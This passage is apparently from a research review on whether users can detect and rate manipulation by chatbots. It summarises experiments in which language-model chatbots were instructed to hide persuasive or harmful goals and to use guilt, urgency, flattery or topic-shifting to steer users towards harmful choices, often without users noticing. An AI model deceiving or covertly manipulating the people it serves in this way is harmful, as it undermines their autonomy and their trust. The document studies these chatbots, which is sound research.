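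The researchers randomly divided their 1,500 participants into three groups. The control group (509 people) saw an ordinary chat window. The second group (494 people) first saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge, which explained that they were about to talk to a chatbot, and a banner repeated this during the chat. The third group (497 people) saw the same card with an intent disclosure added. A highlighted box on it contained the sentence "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", followed by the policy the chatbot would argue for. This group also learned that the chatbot would use facts and expert opinions and was instructed not to reveal its goal, and they could read part of its instructions word for word. Participants had to stay on either card for at least ten seconds.

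The server that ran the chatbot never received information about which group a participant was in, so the chatbot could not behave differently towards people who had seen a notice. The chatbot's instructions were the most effective of the information-based prompts in an earlier experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, which was also the source of the 60 policies. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr mostly picked policies on which people had been easy to persuade, so their results apply to issues where a chatbot changes people's minds.

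In the results table, attitude change and felt deception are group averages. The other figures are estimates for someone who was neutral about the policy beforehand. Because of rounding, the difference between two columns can be off by 0.01.

| Measure | No notice | AI label | AI label and intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in support for the policy (0–100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Persuasion knowledge (1–7) | 4.63 | 4.49 | 5.20 |
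| "Tried to manipulate me" (1–7) | 2.57 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
| "I feel deceived" (1–7) | 1.78 | 1.74 | 2.02 |
| Arguing back in one's head (1–7) | 3.45 | 3.60 | 4.09 |
| Anger (1–7) | 1.72 | 1.74 | 1.87 |
| Warmth towards the chatbot (0–100) | 63.1 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| Acceptability of the campaign's approach (1–7) | 4.85 | 4.80 | 4.46 |

The AI label alone changed perceived manipulation by only 0.05 points. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test to check whether the experiment had been too imprecise to detect a larger effect. Before collecting data, they registered that they would treat a difference of less than 0.4 points in either direction as negligible. The 90 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.13 to 0.22, well inside those limits. The label probably had little effect because nearly everyone knew without it that they were talking to a chatbot.

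The intent disclosure gave people new information. Compared with the label alone, it raised perceived manipulation by 0.62 and persuasion knowledge by 0.71, and it roughly halved the change in people's attitudes. People also argued back more and felt less warmly towards the chatbot. Anger stayed near the bottom of the scale and was not statistically significantly higher than in the label group.

Only 79.1 per cent of the third group later remembered the intent disclosure. Assuming it affected only those people, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it increased their perceived manipulation by 0.78, more than the average effect across the whole group. That assumption is doubtful, because a notice can make someone suspicious even if they have forgotten it by the end of the questionnaire.

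### Noticing without accusing

Across all three groups, persuasion knowledge averaged 4.77, agreement with "tried to manipulate me" 2.80 and feeling deceived 1.85. The same people answered all the questions, and they scored nearly two points higher on average for noticing the persuasion than for accusing the chatbot of manipulation.

Participants hardly needed the notice to recognize that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Persuasion knowledge was above the midpoint of 4 even in the control group, presumably because the chatbot kept producing evidence for one side of a policy question. But participants mostly didn't call this manipulation. Even the third group, who had read that the chatbot was instructed to hide its goal, averaged 3.23, on the "disagree" side of the scale.

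This is good evidence for treating recognition and objection separately, but only when measuring their levels. The disclosure moved both by similar amounts, and the gap between them was 2.06 points without a notice and 1.97 with the intent disclosure. A researcher who asked either question alone would have reached the same conclusion about whether the disclosure worked. But a researcher who asked only about recognition would report that most people saw through the chatbot, while one who asked only about objection would report that most people found nothing wrong with it.

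### People who already agreed

Before the conversation, participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100. Manipulation ratings were 0.47 points lower for each additional 50 points of support. By this estimate, a complete opponent would rate the chatbot 0.94 points higher for manipulation than a complete supporter would, a bigger difference than the intent disclosure made.

The chatbot had instructions to strengthen supporters' agreement with the policy too, yet supporters scored lower on persuasion knowledge, by 0.56 for every 50 points. Since the chatbot was trying to persuade everyone, the opponents who noticed this were right and the supporters who denied it were wrong. People may hear arguments for something they already believe as information rather than persuasion.

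There are other explanations, because nobody assigned participants their opinions. Opponents are more likely to object, and a chatbot will argue against objections, so opponents may really have had pushier conversations. Or supporters may have rated the chatbot better on everything because they liked its message. They also felt warmer towards it and found the campaign more acceptable.

Whatever the reason, a chatbot's score depends partly on its audience, as the threat scores of the organ donation campaigns did. Suppose users' average support before the chat is 80 in one campaign and 20 in another. If the slope holds, the first campaign's chatbot will score about 0.56 lower for manipulation, even if both chatbots have the same instructions. That difference is nearly as large as the effect of the intent disclosure. Researchers can adjust for it by asking users' opinions before the chat.

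Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also tested whether the disclosure affected supporters and opponents differently. They found no clear sign that it did for anger or arguing back, but they did not test this for perceived manipulation.

Prior opinion is still a poor predictor of any one person's rating. It accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in perceived manipulation, and the notices account for about 3 per cent. The rest comes from other differences between participants and from the conversations.

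### The same chatbot, different conversations

All three groups used the same chatbot, but their conversations differed. People who had seen the intent disclosure wrote 3.4 messages on average, compared with 3.0 in the control group. They were also more likely to disagree openly. Of this group, 15.5 per cent used a phrase such as "not convinced" or "I doubt" at least once, about twice the share in either of the other groups. The chatbot answered those objections, so some of the 0.62-point increase could come from the extra round of argument rather than directly from the notice.

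Coding the transcripts for manipulation would have helped to settle this, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not do that. They did use language models to extract the chatbot's factual claims and check them against the web. In every group, the chatbot made about two claims per message, and between 95.2 and 96.3 per cent of them were judged accurate. Its messages were also about the same length across groups. So the third group's chatbot was not noticeably less truthful, but a coder would also look for other things, such as a very one-sided selection of true facts.

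The experiment also can't show which part of the disclosure mattered, because users learned the goal, the method and the order to conceal the goal all at once. People might accept that a campaign's chatbot is meant to change their minds but resent that it was told to hide this.

### A caring agent and a manipulative one

The intent disclosure was true, but Pataranutaporn and colleagues told different groups that the same mental health chatbot (running on GPT-3 or ELIZA) was caring, manipulative or without motives. These descriptions can't all be right, so any differences between the groups show how far a description can change people's judgement, whether or not it is accurate.

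The descriptions affected how much people trusted GPT-3. In their supplement, Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that agreement that the agent was trustworthy averaged 5.13 out of 7 among people who expected it to be caring, 4.59 among those who expected no motives and 3.81 among those who expected manipulation. With ELIZA, the averages were 1.83, 1.88 and 2.02 respectively, and the differences were no larger than chance would produce. Most people strongly agreed that ELIZA often talked nonsense. Apparently, a description can affect how people judge a chatbot when the conversation is plausibly open to more than one interpretation, but it has little effect when the chatbot barely makes sense.

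People were also less likely to believe the negative description than the others. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88 per cent of the people told that the agent was caring believed it, as did 79 per cent of those told that it had no motives, but only 44 per cent of those told that it was manipulative. Ruby Liu, one of the researchers, suggests that the warning made people form their own opinion instead of accepting the description they were given.

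Even 44 per cent may be too high. When people answer in whole numbers, their average is a whole number divided by the number of people, so a reported average limits how large the group could have been. The supplement's averages for people who thought the agent manipulative fit groups of 16 for GPT-3 and 17 for ELIZA. If those were the group sizes, at most a third of the roughly 100 people who received the negative description could have believed it.

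Trust differed much more by what people came to believe about the agent than by what the researchers had told them. GPT-3 users who concluded that the agent was manipulative gave it 2.38 for trustworthiness, compared with 5.17 from those who concluded that it cared. But people were not randomly assigned to these beliefs. Some may have distrusted the agent because they thought it was manipulative, while others may have had a frustrating chat and then chosen manipulation from the list of motives.

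Here too, the conversations changed along with the beliefs. When users thought the GPT-3 agent was manipulative, the messages on both sides became more negative as the chat went on. A suspicious user writes curt messages, the model replies curtly, and the user then has more reason to be suspicious. GPT-3 is old, and later models may keep a steadier tone, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants also argued more with a much newer model after learning its goal.

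### Naming the tactics during the chat

A notice before the conversation doesn't identify which remarks users should distrust. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that marks them. Their 488 American participants asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden incentive, which the researchers had adapted from Shen and colleagues' study. For example, it might push someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. Each participant sent seven to ten messages. After the chatbot's third reply, 238 participants saw a notice warning that it could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply showed the type of pressure (emotional, cognitive or social). Users could open a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the incentive it might serve.

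The chatbot generated the tags itself. Before writing each reply, it had to choose at most one tactic and one incentive, and the interface displayed that choice. The researchers therefore didn't have to detect manipulation in the text, which proved hard. When two of them independently labelled 100 replies, they agreed only moderately. The tags show what the chatbot planned to do, which a careful reader might not have found in the reply.

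Smith and colleagues did not ask whether the chatbot had tried to manipulate people, but they did ask about closely related judgements.

| Rating after the chat (1–7) | Without tags | With tags |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| The chatbot was ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 |
| The chatbot was capable | 5.09 | 4.09 |
| The advice was biased towards a conclusion | 4.30 | 5.55 |
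| Intends to act on some of the advice | 4.24 | 3.23 |

Without the tags, people tended to think well of a chatbot that was working against them. With the tags, people thought much worse of its character and somewhat worse of its ability. Their beliefs moved only 3.3 points (out of 100) towards the harmful view, compared with 15.3 without the tags.

These effects are large, but the two groups may not have faced equally manipulative chatbots, because the chatbot had instructions to back off when a user resisted. If the tags made people resist, they also made the chatbot gentler, which would help explain why beliefs changed so little. The difference in ratings would then understate how much the tags changed people's view of the same behaviour.

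After the chat, the researchers told everyone that they had instructed the chatbot to use manipulative tactics, revealed its hidden incentive and asked for some of the ratings again. These second ratings are easier to interpret because the conversation was over and only the user's information could change. Among people who had seen no tags, the rating for bias rose from 4.30 to 5.28, most of the way to the 5.55 that the other group had given before the debriefing. Their rating for accuracy fell from 4.91 to 3.93, although the debriefing had not told them that any particular statement was false. It may be sensible to doubt facts from a source with a hidden agenda, but people who have just heard that a chatbot was manipulative may also guess, when they see the same questions again, that the researchers expect them to rate it worse.

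Few people confronted the chatbot about its motives, even when they could see the tags. Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages from the group with tags and found that only 4.6 per cent questioned the chatbot's intentions or told it to stop manipulating. In 40.5 per cent, the user went along with the conversation without resisting. People who pushed back usually disputed the advice itself.

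### Advertising in the answers

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people a chatbot with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled ones. People had trouble noticing the advertisements, and they gave higher ratings to answers with unlabelled ones. But once they learned about the advertising, they found it manipulative and intrusive, and trusted the chatbot less. A favourable rating of a chatbot with hidden advertising may therefore last only until users find out about it.

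A label doesn't always have this effect. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book after using either a search engine or a chatbot. A fifth of the books, picked at random, were sponsored. When the chatbot had instructions to promote them, 61.2 per cent of people chose a sponsored book. Among people who used the same kind of chatbot but were warned beforehand that it would promote certain books, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each of them, 55.5 per cent chose one. The difference of 5.7 points could be due to chance.

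A real drop is also possible, since the margin of error allows for one of about 12 points. But even that would remove less than a third of the chatbot's influence, measured from the 20 per cent who would pick a sponsored book at random, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure removed half. The tasks were very different, which may fully explain the gap. A sponsored novel can still be good, so someone who knows about the sponsorship has less reason to refuse it than to refuse a campaign's opinion. The warnings also differed, because the book buyers could not read the chatbot's instructions.

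Salvi and colleagues measured whether people had noticed the promotion, not whether they felt manipulated. They asked people whether the system had seemed biased or steered them towards certain products, and if so, which ones. On average, 17.9 per cent of people's answers correctly identified sponsored books without the label and 35.1 per cent did with it, counting anyone who reported no bias as zero. So most people who had received a warning and seen the labels still failed this test. They may have taken "Sponsored" as a fact about the book and not as a reason to doubt what the chatbot said about it. In the terms of the persuasion knowledge model, this would mean they recognised the advertisement without recognising the persuasion that came with it.

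Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and could change their choice after the researchers identified the sponsored books. In each group whose chatbot had promoted sponsored books, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, from roughly a third. The drop was just as large among people who had seen sponsorship labels all along. Salvi and colleagues interpret it as reactance to perceived manipulation. That may be right, but someone who feels no resentment could also value a book less after learning why the chatbot praised it.

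### Correcting a rating or suggesting one

The increase after Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure has two plausible explanations. People may have judged the chatbot too kindly because they lacked a relevant fact, and the disclosure corrected them. Or the disclosure may have suggested that something was wrong, and they repeated that suggestion in the questionnaire.

The second reading fits the persuasion knowledge scores best. People who have read that a chatbot is "instructed to change your opinion" hardly need to look at its messages to agree that it was "trying to influence my opinion". Some of the 0.71-point increase must therefore come from remembering the card. The notice didn't include the word "manipulate", so that rating required a further inference, and the average of 3.23 shows that people didn't make it automatically.

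After the disclosure, people argued back and the chatbot persuaded them less. This shows that they took the notice seriously, but it doesn't prove that the disclosure did more than supply an answer, or that people then judged the chatbot more accurately. A false notice might have had the same effect. Pataranutaporn and colleagues' participants rated and treated an agent differently because of descriptions that could not all be true.

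Calling the change a correction also assumes that there is a right answer. There is one for persuasion knowledge, since the chatbot was certainly trying to persuade. For manipulation, the right answer depends on the definition. If a manipulative partner pushes people towards a hidden goal, as in Shen and colleagues' question, control participants who chose 1 were mistaken and the disclosure moved people in the right direction. If manipulation requires trickery or an appeal that bypasses reason, a chatbot that offers mostly accurate evidence may deserve a low rating, in which case the disclosure made the ratings less accurate.

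The ratings also conflict with the definition based on a hidden goal. The goal was hidden from the control group but not from the people who had read the disclosure, so by that definition the chatbot manipulated the control group more. Yet the informed group rated it as more manipulative. They even felt slightly more deceived (2.02 against 1.78), although only they knew the truth beforehand. They were probably judging what the chatbot had tried to do, as the wording "tried to manipulate me" invites, rather than whether it had succeeded.

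To separate the two readings, a researcher would need to test a persuasive chatbot and a neutral one, giving some users of each the same notice about persuasive intent. Suppose that without the notice, the neutral chatbot scores 2.0 for manipulation and the persuasive one 2.6. If the notice raises both scores by 0.6, it is only suggesting an answer, because it has the same effect when it is false. If it raises the persuasive chatbot's score to 3.2 and leaves the neutral one's at 2.0, people must be checking the notice against what the chatbot writes. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested only a persuasive chatbot, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues varied the description without giving the agent a matching motive.

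## Can people report manipulation that works by being hidden?

People gave Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot lower manipulation ratings when they didn't know its instructions. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to find manipulative chatbots by asking users, because a chatbot that conceals its purpose well may look harmless. A short argument turns the worry into a general objection:

1. Manipulation works by staying hidden from its target.
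2. People cannot report what is hidden from them.
3. Therefore, targets' ratings miss the manipulation that succeeds.

If this is right, ratings could lead a researcher to prefer the more dangerous of two chatbots. Suppose two shop chatbots each try a trick on 100 customers. Customers who see through it refuse to buy and rate the chatbot 6 for manipulation, while the others buy and rate it 2. If 80 customers see through the first chatbot's trick and only 20 see through the second's, the first makes 20 sales with an average rating of 5.2, while the second makes 80 sales with an average of 2.8.

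### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who write about online manipulation, argue that manipulation has to be hidden. As Shen and colleagues summarise their view, a manipulator covertly pursues an aim that the user hasn't agreed to and has no reason to suspect, whereas a persuader argues openly for something the user can judge on its merits. The customer in the sports shop can allow for the assistant's remark about low stock only if he realises it is meant to hurry him. If he doesn't, the decision is less his own.

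The philosopher Robert Noggle counts both trickery and pressure as manipulation, and pressure often works in the open. Suppose a man plans to go skiing at Christmas, and his mother tells him that she will manage perfectly well alone, as she did last year. He cancels the trip, though he could have described exactly what she was doing even as he cancelled. Shen and colleagues cite Noggle for the idea of covert influence that bypasses reason, which describes trickery much better than pressure like the mother's. Their taxonomy covers both, since it treats hiddenness as a matter of degree.

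Ratings can register guilt trips whether or not manipulation has to be hidden, because people who fill in a questionnaire go by their own idea of manipulation. Muir and colleagues' participants applied the word to overt, harmful techniques, and readers applied it to the companion apps' needy goodbyes. Someone who thinks manipulation must be hidden could reply that the mother is pressuring her son rather than manipulating him, or that she must be hiding something, perhaps an invitation from her sister. But some guilt trips contain nothing false, and calling them "pressure" only narrows what philosophers mean by "manipulation".

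Even under the strict definition, the influence has to stay hidden only until it has worked, so people may discover it before they answer the questionnaire. A customer who buys the shoes and sees forty more pairs in the storeroom two hours later can then report the manipulation, though he couldn't have done so at the till. But in most chatbot studies, people answer the questionnaire within minutes of the conversation, so they have little chance to discover hidden influence.

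### Noticing part of it

People almost certainly cannot report what is completely hidden from them, but they may notice one part of an attempt at manipulation without noticing the others. Suppose the woman with the health chatbot finds that it keeps mentioning a certain brand of insole when it gives her advice on walking. She feels pushed, but she doesn't know who profits from the insoles and couldn't say what the chatbot does to make her want them. She can still honestly choose 5 for "tried to manipulate me", although she would find it harder to answer Shen and colleagues' question about a hidden incentive.

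People can also recognise both the tactic and the motive but be wrong about the effect on themselves. HKUST Business School (2010) describes an experiment in which participants read a leaflet where a department store flattered its customers. According to Scientific American, the leaflet praised readers' sense of style and eye for fashion, and the participants overwhelmingly recognised this as flattery with an ulterior motive. They corrected for the flattery in their considered opinion of the store, but they kept a favourable gut reaction that they were unaware of, and it shaped their attitude more in the long run. If asked directly, participants would have reported this attempt at manipulation, even though it partly worked.

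*Sales and sincerity* (2008), a study of recommendations between consumers, found a similar split. When the encounter brought to mind the norms of friendship rather than selling, people thought the person recommending the product was less sincere but were more willing to accept the offer. The example of the two shop chatbots was therefore too simple, because people who see through a trick may still buy.

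### Busy customers and idle observers

Whether people become suspicious depends partly on what else they have to think about. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, tested this in several experiments on how people judge a salesperson, comparing targets, who took the customer's part, with observers, who only followed the encounter. A target has to choose a product and keep up a conversation, while an observer can give the salesperson full attention.

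Campbell and Kirmani also varied the accessibility of an ulterior motive, meaning how readily it comes to mind. According to Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*, they did this by changing when the salesperson flattered the customer. A compliment on a jacket makes people think of the sale if it comes before the customer has paid, but it has no such obvious purpose afterward.

According to the theory behind the experiments, people judge someone in two steps. They first form an impression automatically, such as "she seems nice". They may then correct it ("she probably gets a commission"), but this takes effort, and a busy person may never do it. When the salesperson's motive was easy to think of, both targets and observers used their persuasion knowledge to judge her. When it was less obvious, targets were less likely than observers to use that knowledge, and they found her more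 sincere.

In further experiments, bringing persuasion motives to mind in an unrelated task before the encounter made busy targets more suspicious, while bringing other ideas to mind could keep even observers from becoming suspicious. According to Xing's notes, reminders of motives raised suspicion but reminders of sales tactics in general did not. So a target who misses an ulterior motive may know enough to recognise it but not have thought of it at the time.

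Mental load may not explain the whole gap between targets and observers. Being complimented is pleasant, but watching somebody else receive a compliment can be unpleasant. HKUST Business School (2016) reports an argument that observers react badly even to flattery that gives no grounds for suspicion, because they envy the person who receives it. An observer's lower opinion of the salesperson therefore does not prove that the observer understands her better than the target does.

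Evidence about targets alone avoids this problem. In a second study, *Sales and sincerity* tested how people respond when someone recommending a product discloses a financial motive. The disclosure affected people's opinion of the recommender only if they could give the conversation their full attention. Attention therefore helped people use what they had learned, but this made their opinion more favourable rather than harsher.

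These findings suggest that a chatbot user may notice more when filling in the questionnaire than he did during the chat. While chatting, he was busy with his own problem. Afterwards, he has time to think, and a question about manipulation brings a possible motive to mind. He becomes an observer of his own conversation, though he has to rely on memory.

### Suspicion in real shops

Customers can also suspect too much. In *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions*, Main (2004) had people respond to written scenarios in which a clerk flattered a customer. When the flattery came before a purchase, they correctly allowed for the clerk's ulterior motive, but when it came afterwards, they reacted more negatively than Main thought the situation warranted. In a field experiment, the timing made little difference to real shoppers, who responded simply to whether the clerk had flattered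 them. UBC News describes the published version of this research, in which 102 students bought sunglasses at a kiosk on campus.

Main calls shoppers' reaction to flattery after a sale a "sinister attribution error", meaning that they suspect bad motives without good reason. That seems a little unfair, because a clerk who has already sold the sunglasses may still want to prevent a return or bring the customer back next month. Still, these shoppers were warier than Campbell and Kirmani's theory would predict for busy people who could see no obvious motive. Perhaps being at a sales counter reminds shoppers that the clerk is there to sell, regardless of what she says or when she says it.

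A later experiment in *Sensitivity to Ulterior Motives in Retail Settings* (Main, Guo and White, 2019) shows that people can know about a motive without acting on it. A young man offered chocolate samples to 84 passers-by at a university, introducing himself as either a consultant for the chocolate company or a student research assistant. People who had worked as salesclerks stayed 3.7 minutes with the student but only 2.8 with the consultant. Those without sales experience stayed 3.1 minutes with either.

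The inexperienced shoppers behaved as if they had missed the difference. But when the researchers asked roughly 30 other people in a pretest whether the man had probably tried to sell something, the average was 5.48 out of 7 for the consultant and 3.41 for the student. The pretest may have included former salesclerks, and the time people spend at a table doesn't measure suspicion. Even so, the contrast is a reason not to conclude from people's behaviour alone that they noticed nothing.

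### Advice from a chatbot with a secret goal

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested influence and awareness in the same people. Their 233 participants asked a chatbot for advice on either purchases or emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each participant worked through three invented situations, each with one option that was best for the person described and three that were harmful. For example, someone looking for a fitness tracker within a budget might end up with a product that didn't exist, cost too much or required a subscription. Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

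All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o. The neutral one was told to serve the user's interests. Another had a hidden goal of earning points, with 100 for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the best one. A third had the same goal and a list of 11 tactics, including flattery, urgency and guilt trips.

| | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and list of tactics |
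|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchases** | 40 people | 38 people | 38 people |
| Changed to a harmful option (share of situations) | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Called the chatbot helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| **Emotional difficulties** | 39 people | 37 people | 41 people |
| Changed to a harmful option (share of situations) | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
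| Called the chatbot helpful | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 2.6% | 8.1% | 9.8% |

The high figures for helpfulness don't show that people were largely unaware of the manipulation, although Sabour and colleagues take them as a sign of this. A chatbot can explain fitness trackers very clearly while steering the user to the wrong one. In the table, 11 of the shoppers whose chatbot had the list of tactics mentioned an ulterior motive, but only 8 did not call the chatbot helpful, so at least 3 called it helpful and also mentioned an ulterior motive.

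The comments about ulterior motives are better evidence. Of the 38 shoppers whose chatbot had hidden goals but no list, 5 made such a comment. Even if all five changed to a harmful option in all three situations, they would account for only 15 of the group's 70 harmful changes, so at least 55 came from people who made no such comment. Some of those people would have changed their minds with the neutral chatbot too, but the difference between the groups is too large for that to explain all of these changes. This is the study's best support for the argument that successful manipulation goes unreported.

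The count of suspicious participants relies on the assumption that people who didn't mention suspicion hadn't noticed anything. Sabour and colleagues asked whether the chatbot was helpful and what people's overall impressions were, but not about its motives. To be counted, a participant had to notice something, remember it, think it worth mentioning, and write it clearly enough for the researchers to code it as suspicion. Someone who vaguely felt steered, or who noticed and didn't mind, could easily have written about the quality of the advice instead.

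A direct question removes most of these obstacles. When Smith and colleagues asked directly about bias in their chatbot's advice, even users who had seen no warning averaged slightly above the midpoint of the scale. Nobody knows what proportion of suspicious shoppers say so unprompted. If half of those who suspected the chatbot without the list of tactics did, then about 26 per cent of its shoppers suspected it. If only a quarter did, the figure is about 53 per cent.

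A direct question can itself create suspicion, so researchers would have to ask the neutral group the same question. The zero in the table is also uncertain, because 0 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent.

The groups are also too small to support every contrast in the table. After correction for multiple comparisons, comments about ulterior motives differ clearly only between the neutral chatbot and the one with the list of tactics, and only for purchases. The increase from 13.2 to 28.9 per cent could be due to chance. The two manipulative chatbots changed people's choices about equally often, so if the increase is real, the list made the manipulation easier to notice but not more effective. Ratings would then reflect how recognisable a chatbot's tactics were more than how much they influenced people.

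With the list of tactics, 11 of 38 people who were shopping mentioned a motive, compared with 4 of 41 who were seeking emotional advice. A simple test gives p = .03 for this difference, without correcting for other comparisons. Campbell and Kirmani's idea of accessibility may explain it. People are used to the idea that someone recommending a product may profit from it, but they have less reason to ask what a chatbot would gain from encouraging them to withdraw from a friend.

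The chatbot's tactics also differed between topics. It used urgency in 3.0 per cent of its replies about purchases and 0.3 per cent of those about emotional difficulties. It tried to make the harmful option feel pleasant in 29.8 per cent of replies about purchases and 45.8 per cent of those about emotional difficulties. This second tactic is harder to recognise than a deal that ends today, which many shoppers will have seen before, because a comforting reply that makes avoidance sound attractive can look like kindness.

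Participants in this study chose on behalf of an invented person and had none of their own money at stake, so they were not quite ordinary targets of manipulation. This could have left them freer to examine the chatbot as an observer would, or given them less reason to try.

### What users can and cannot notice

Users can rate manipulation that they feel or recognise, such as guilt, urgency, heavy flattery or advice that keeps returning to one product, even if they don't know its goal or have given in to it. The son who cancelled his skiing trip, for example, could easily answer the questionnaire.

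Whether people can report other tactics depends on the circumstances. In Sabour and colleagues' study, the chatbot with the list of tactics changed the subject in 23.1 per cent of its replies about purchases to draw attention away from an option's drawbacks. A user thinking about the price may notice that the chatbot avoids discussing it, while one comparing battery life may not. Asking users afterwards whether the chatbot avoided any of their questions could help them remember, and would probably work better than asking only whether it was manipulative.

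People will tend not to report manipulation when the evidence lies outside the conversation. Suppose a shop's chatbot recommends three pairs of running shoes and leaves out a fourth, which would suit the customer best but earns the shop very little. Everything the chatbot writes is polite and true. The customer gives it the lowest rating for manipulation, and rereading the conversation wouldn't change his mind. He would need the shop's stock list and its profit on each pair to discover what had happened.

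## Do users and coders agree about the same conversation?

The man who bought the cushioned running shoes gave the shop's chatbot a 2 for manipulation, but the research assistant who read his transcript labelled it manipulative. To find out how often users and coders disagree like this, a researcher needs many conversations that each have a rating from the user and a label from a coder who doesn't know that rating.

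A correlation measures how closely the coders' scores rise and fall with the users' ratings, but ignores the general level of the scores. It is 1 if the codes rise in exact proportion to the ratings and 0 if there is no such tendency. If a coder always scored conversations three points higher than the user did, the correlation would be perfect, even though the user would answer 2 ("he was only advising me") where the coder answered 5. A study of agreement should therefore also report both averages, and how often one party scores a conversation above the midpoint and the other below it.

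### What researchers have compared

Several chatbot studies collected judgements from users and also examined what the chatbot wrote. The table shows how they used both.

| Study | Users' judgements | Information about the chatbot's messages | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Manipulation, one item | Scores from annotators and from automatic detectors | Detectors against belief change |
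| Akbulut and colleagues | Impressions, such as helpfulness and objectivity | A model's codes for eight manipulative cues | Cues against changes in belief and behaviour |
| Smith and colleagues | Intentions, ethics, bias | Tactics that the chatbot said it was using | Users with and without tags |
| Sabour and colleagues | Helpfulness, overall impressions | Tactics in each reply | Averages by type of chatbot |
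| De Freitas and colleagues | Manipulation, from people who read one reply | Coders' labels for the replies | Averages by reply |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Manipulation, one item | Accuracy of factual claims | Averages by notice |

None of the six gives a correlation between users' manipulation ratings and the codes coders gave the same transcripts. The nearest equivalent for persuasion between people may be *PersuasionForGood* (2019), a collection of conversations in which one person asks another to give to charity. In *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) describe the collection as annotated for persuasion, and Shen and colleagues list real donations as its outcome. A donation may mean that the persuasion worked, but it doesn't show how the donor felt about it.

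The largest of the chatbot studies is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. About a third read cards that favoured one side of a question about public policy, investments or food supplements. The rest discussed the question with a chatbot that secretly argued for one side. Some chatbots had instructions to use manipulative cues, while others had only the hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive.

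The researchers then used a language model to detect eight cues, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency, in the conversations about public policy. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies from the chatbots instructed to manipulate and 8.8 per cent of replies from the others. The researchers had checked the model's labels against human annotations of 499 chatbot messages. Participants also rated their impressions of the chatbot on five-point scales, and Akbulut and colleagues report these ratings by topic. For example, people found it less helpful and more repetitive when it discussed supplements.

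The researchers compared the cues with what people later believed and did. Appeals to fear or guilt correlated with less movement towards the chatbot's position, while maligning other people and making users doubt their surroundings correlated with more. These correlations are exploratory because the researchers did not correct them for the number of tests.

A chatbot may turn to guilt when a user is already resisting, so a link between guilt and resistance doesn't by itself show that guilt backfires because people notice it. The same problem would affect a correlation between codes and manipulation ratings. If opponents of a policy have pushier conversations and also judge the chatbot more harshly, coders and users will appear to agree partly because both scores reflect the user's prior opinion.

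### The PUPPET conversations

Shen and colleagues' study, part of a project called PUPPET, comes closest to this comparison because each of its 1,035 participants both talked with a chatbot and rated how manipulative it was. Before asking for advice, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they believed a related statement, such as that AI can provide emotional support. They then exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with a GPT-4o chatbot and rated the statement again.

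The chatbot had six versions. Two were neutral and had instructions to present balanced pros and cons. Two had a harmful hidden incentive, and two had a benign one. One version of each kind also received the participant's answers to a questionnaire about personality, values and circumstances.

Before each reply, a chatbot with an incentive received three randomly chosen tactics, one emotional, one social and one attention-based. It could use one or none, and it recorded its choice alongside the reply. The harmful and benign chatbots had the same instructions apart from the incentive.

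Chatbots with harmful incentives moved people's beliefs by about 10 points in the intended direction, whether or not the chatbot had personal information (10.4 points with it and 9.7 without). Benign incentives had no clear effect. Shen and colleagues suggest people already held many of the beliefs the benign chatbots promoted, so their beliefs had less room to change.

Comparing the benign chatbots with the harmful ones would be an informative test of agreement between users and coders. Coders should find roughly the same number of tactics in both sets of transcripts, unless the incentive affected which tactics the model chose. Users who follow the questionnaire's definition should also give both kinds a high rating, since both have a hidden incentive. But if users call only the harmful chatbots manipulative, they are judging what the advice leads to, which a count of tactics would not measure.

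The paper does not show which of these happened. It gives the wording of the manipulation question, but neither the main text nor the appendices report any results for it, such as group averages or correlations with other measures. Shen and colleagues promised to release their data. If the release includes the answers to this question, other researchers could code the transcripts and calculate the missing correlation.

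They would need to do much of that coding themselves. Two annotators scored 17 of the 1,035 conversations, and their manipulation scores agreed with an alpha of .61. A language model judge's scores correlated with the annotators' scores at .57, but the paper does not say which of the scored qualities this figure refers to.

### Detectors and changes of belief

Shen and colleagues tested whether automatic detectors could predict how much people's beliefs changed. They took prompts from four earlier projects on manipulation and persuasion and used GPT-4o to apply them to all 1,035 conversations. One prompt was for detecting whether a conversation contained mental manipulation, and another was for rating persuasiveness from 1 to 5.

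The persuasiveness rating correlated at .137 with the size of the belief change, accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation. The other eight scores had correlations between −.049 and .039. With this many conversations, a correlation of only about .06 would be statistically significant, so a lack of data does not explain the weak correlations.

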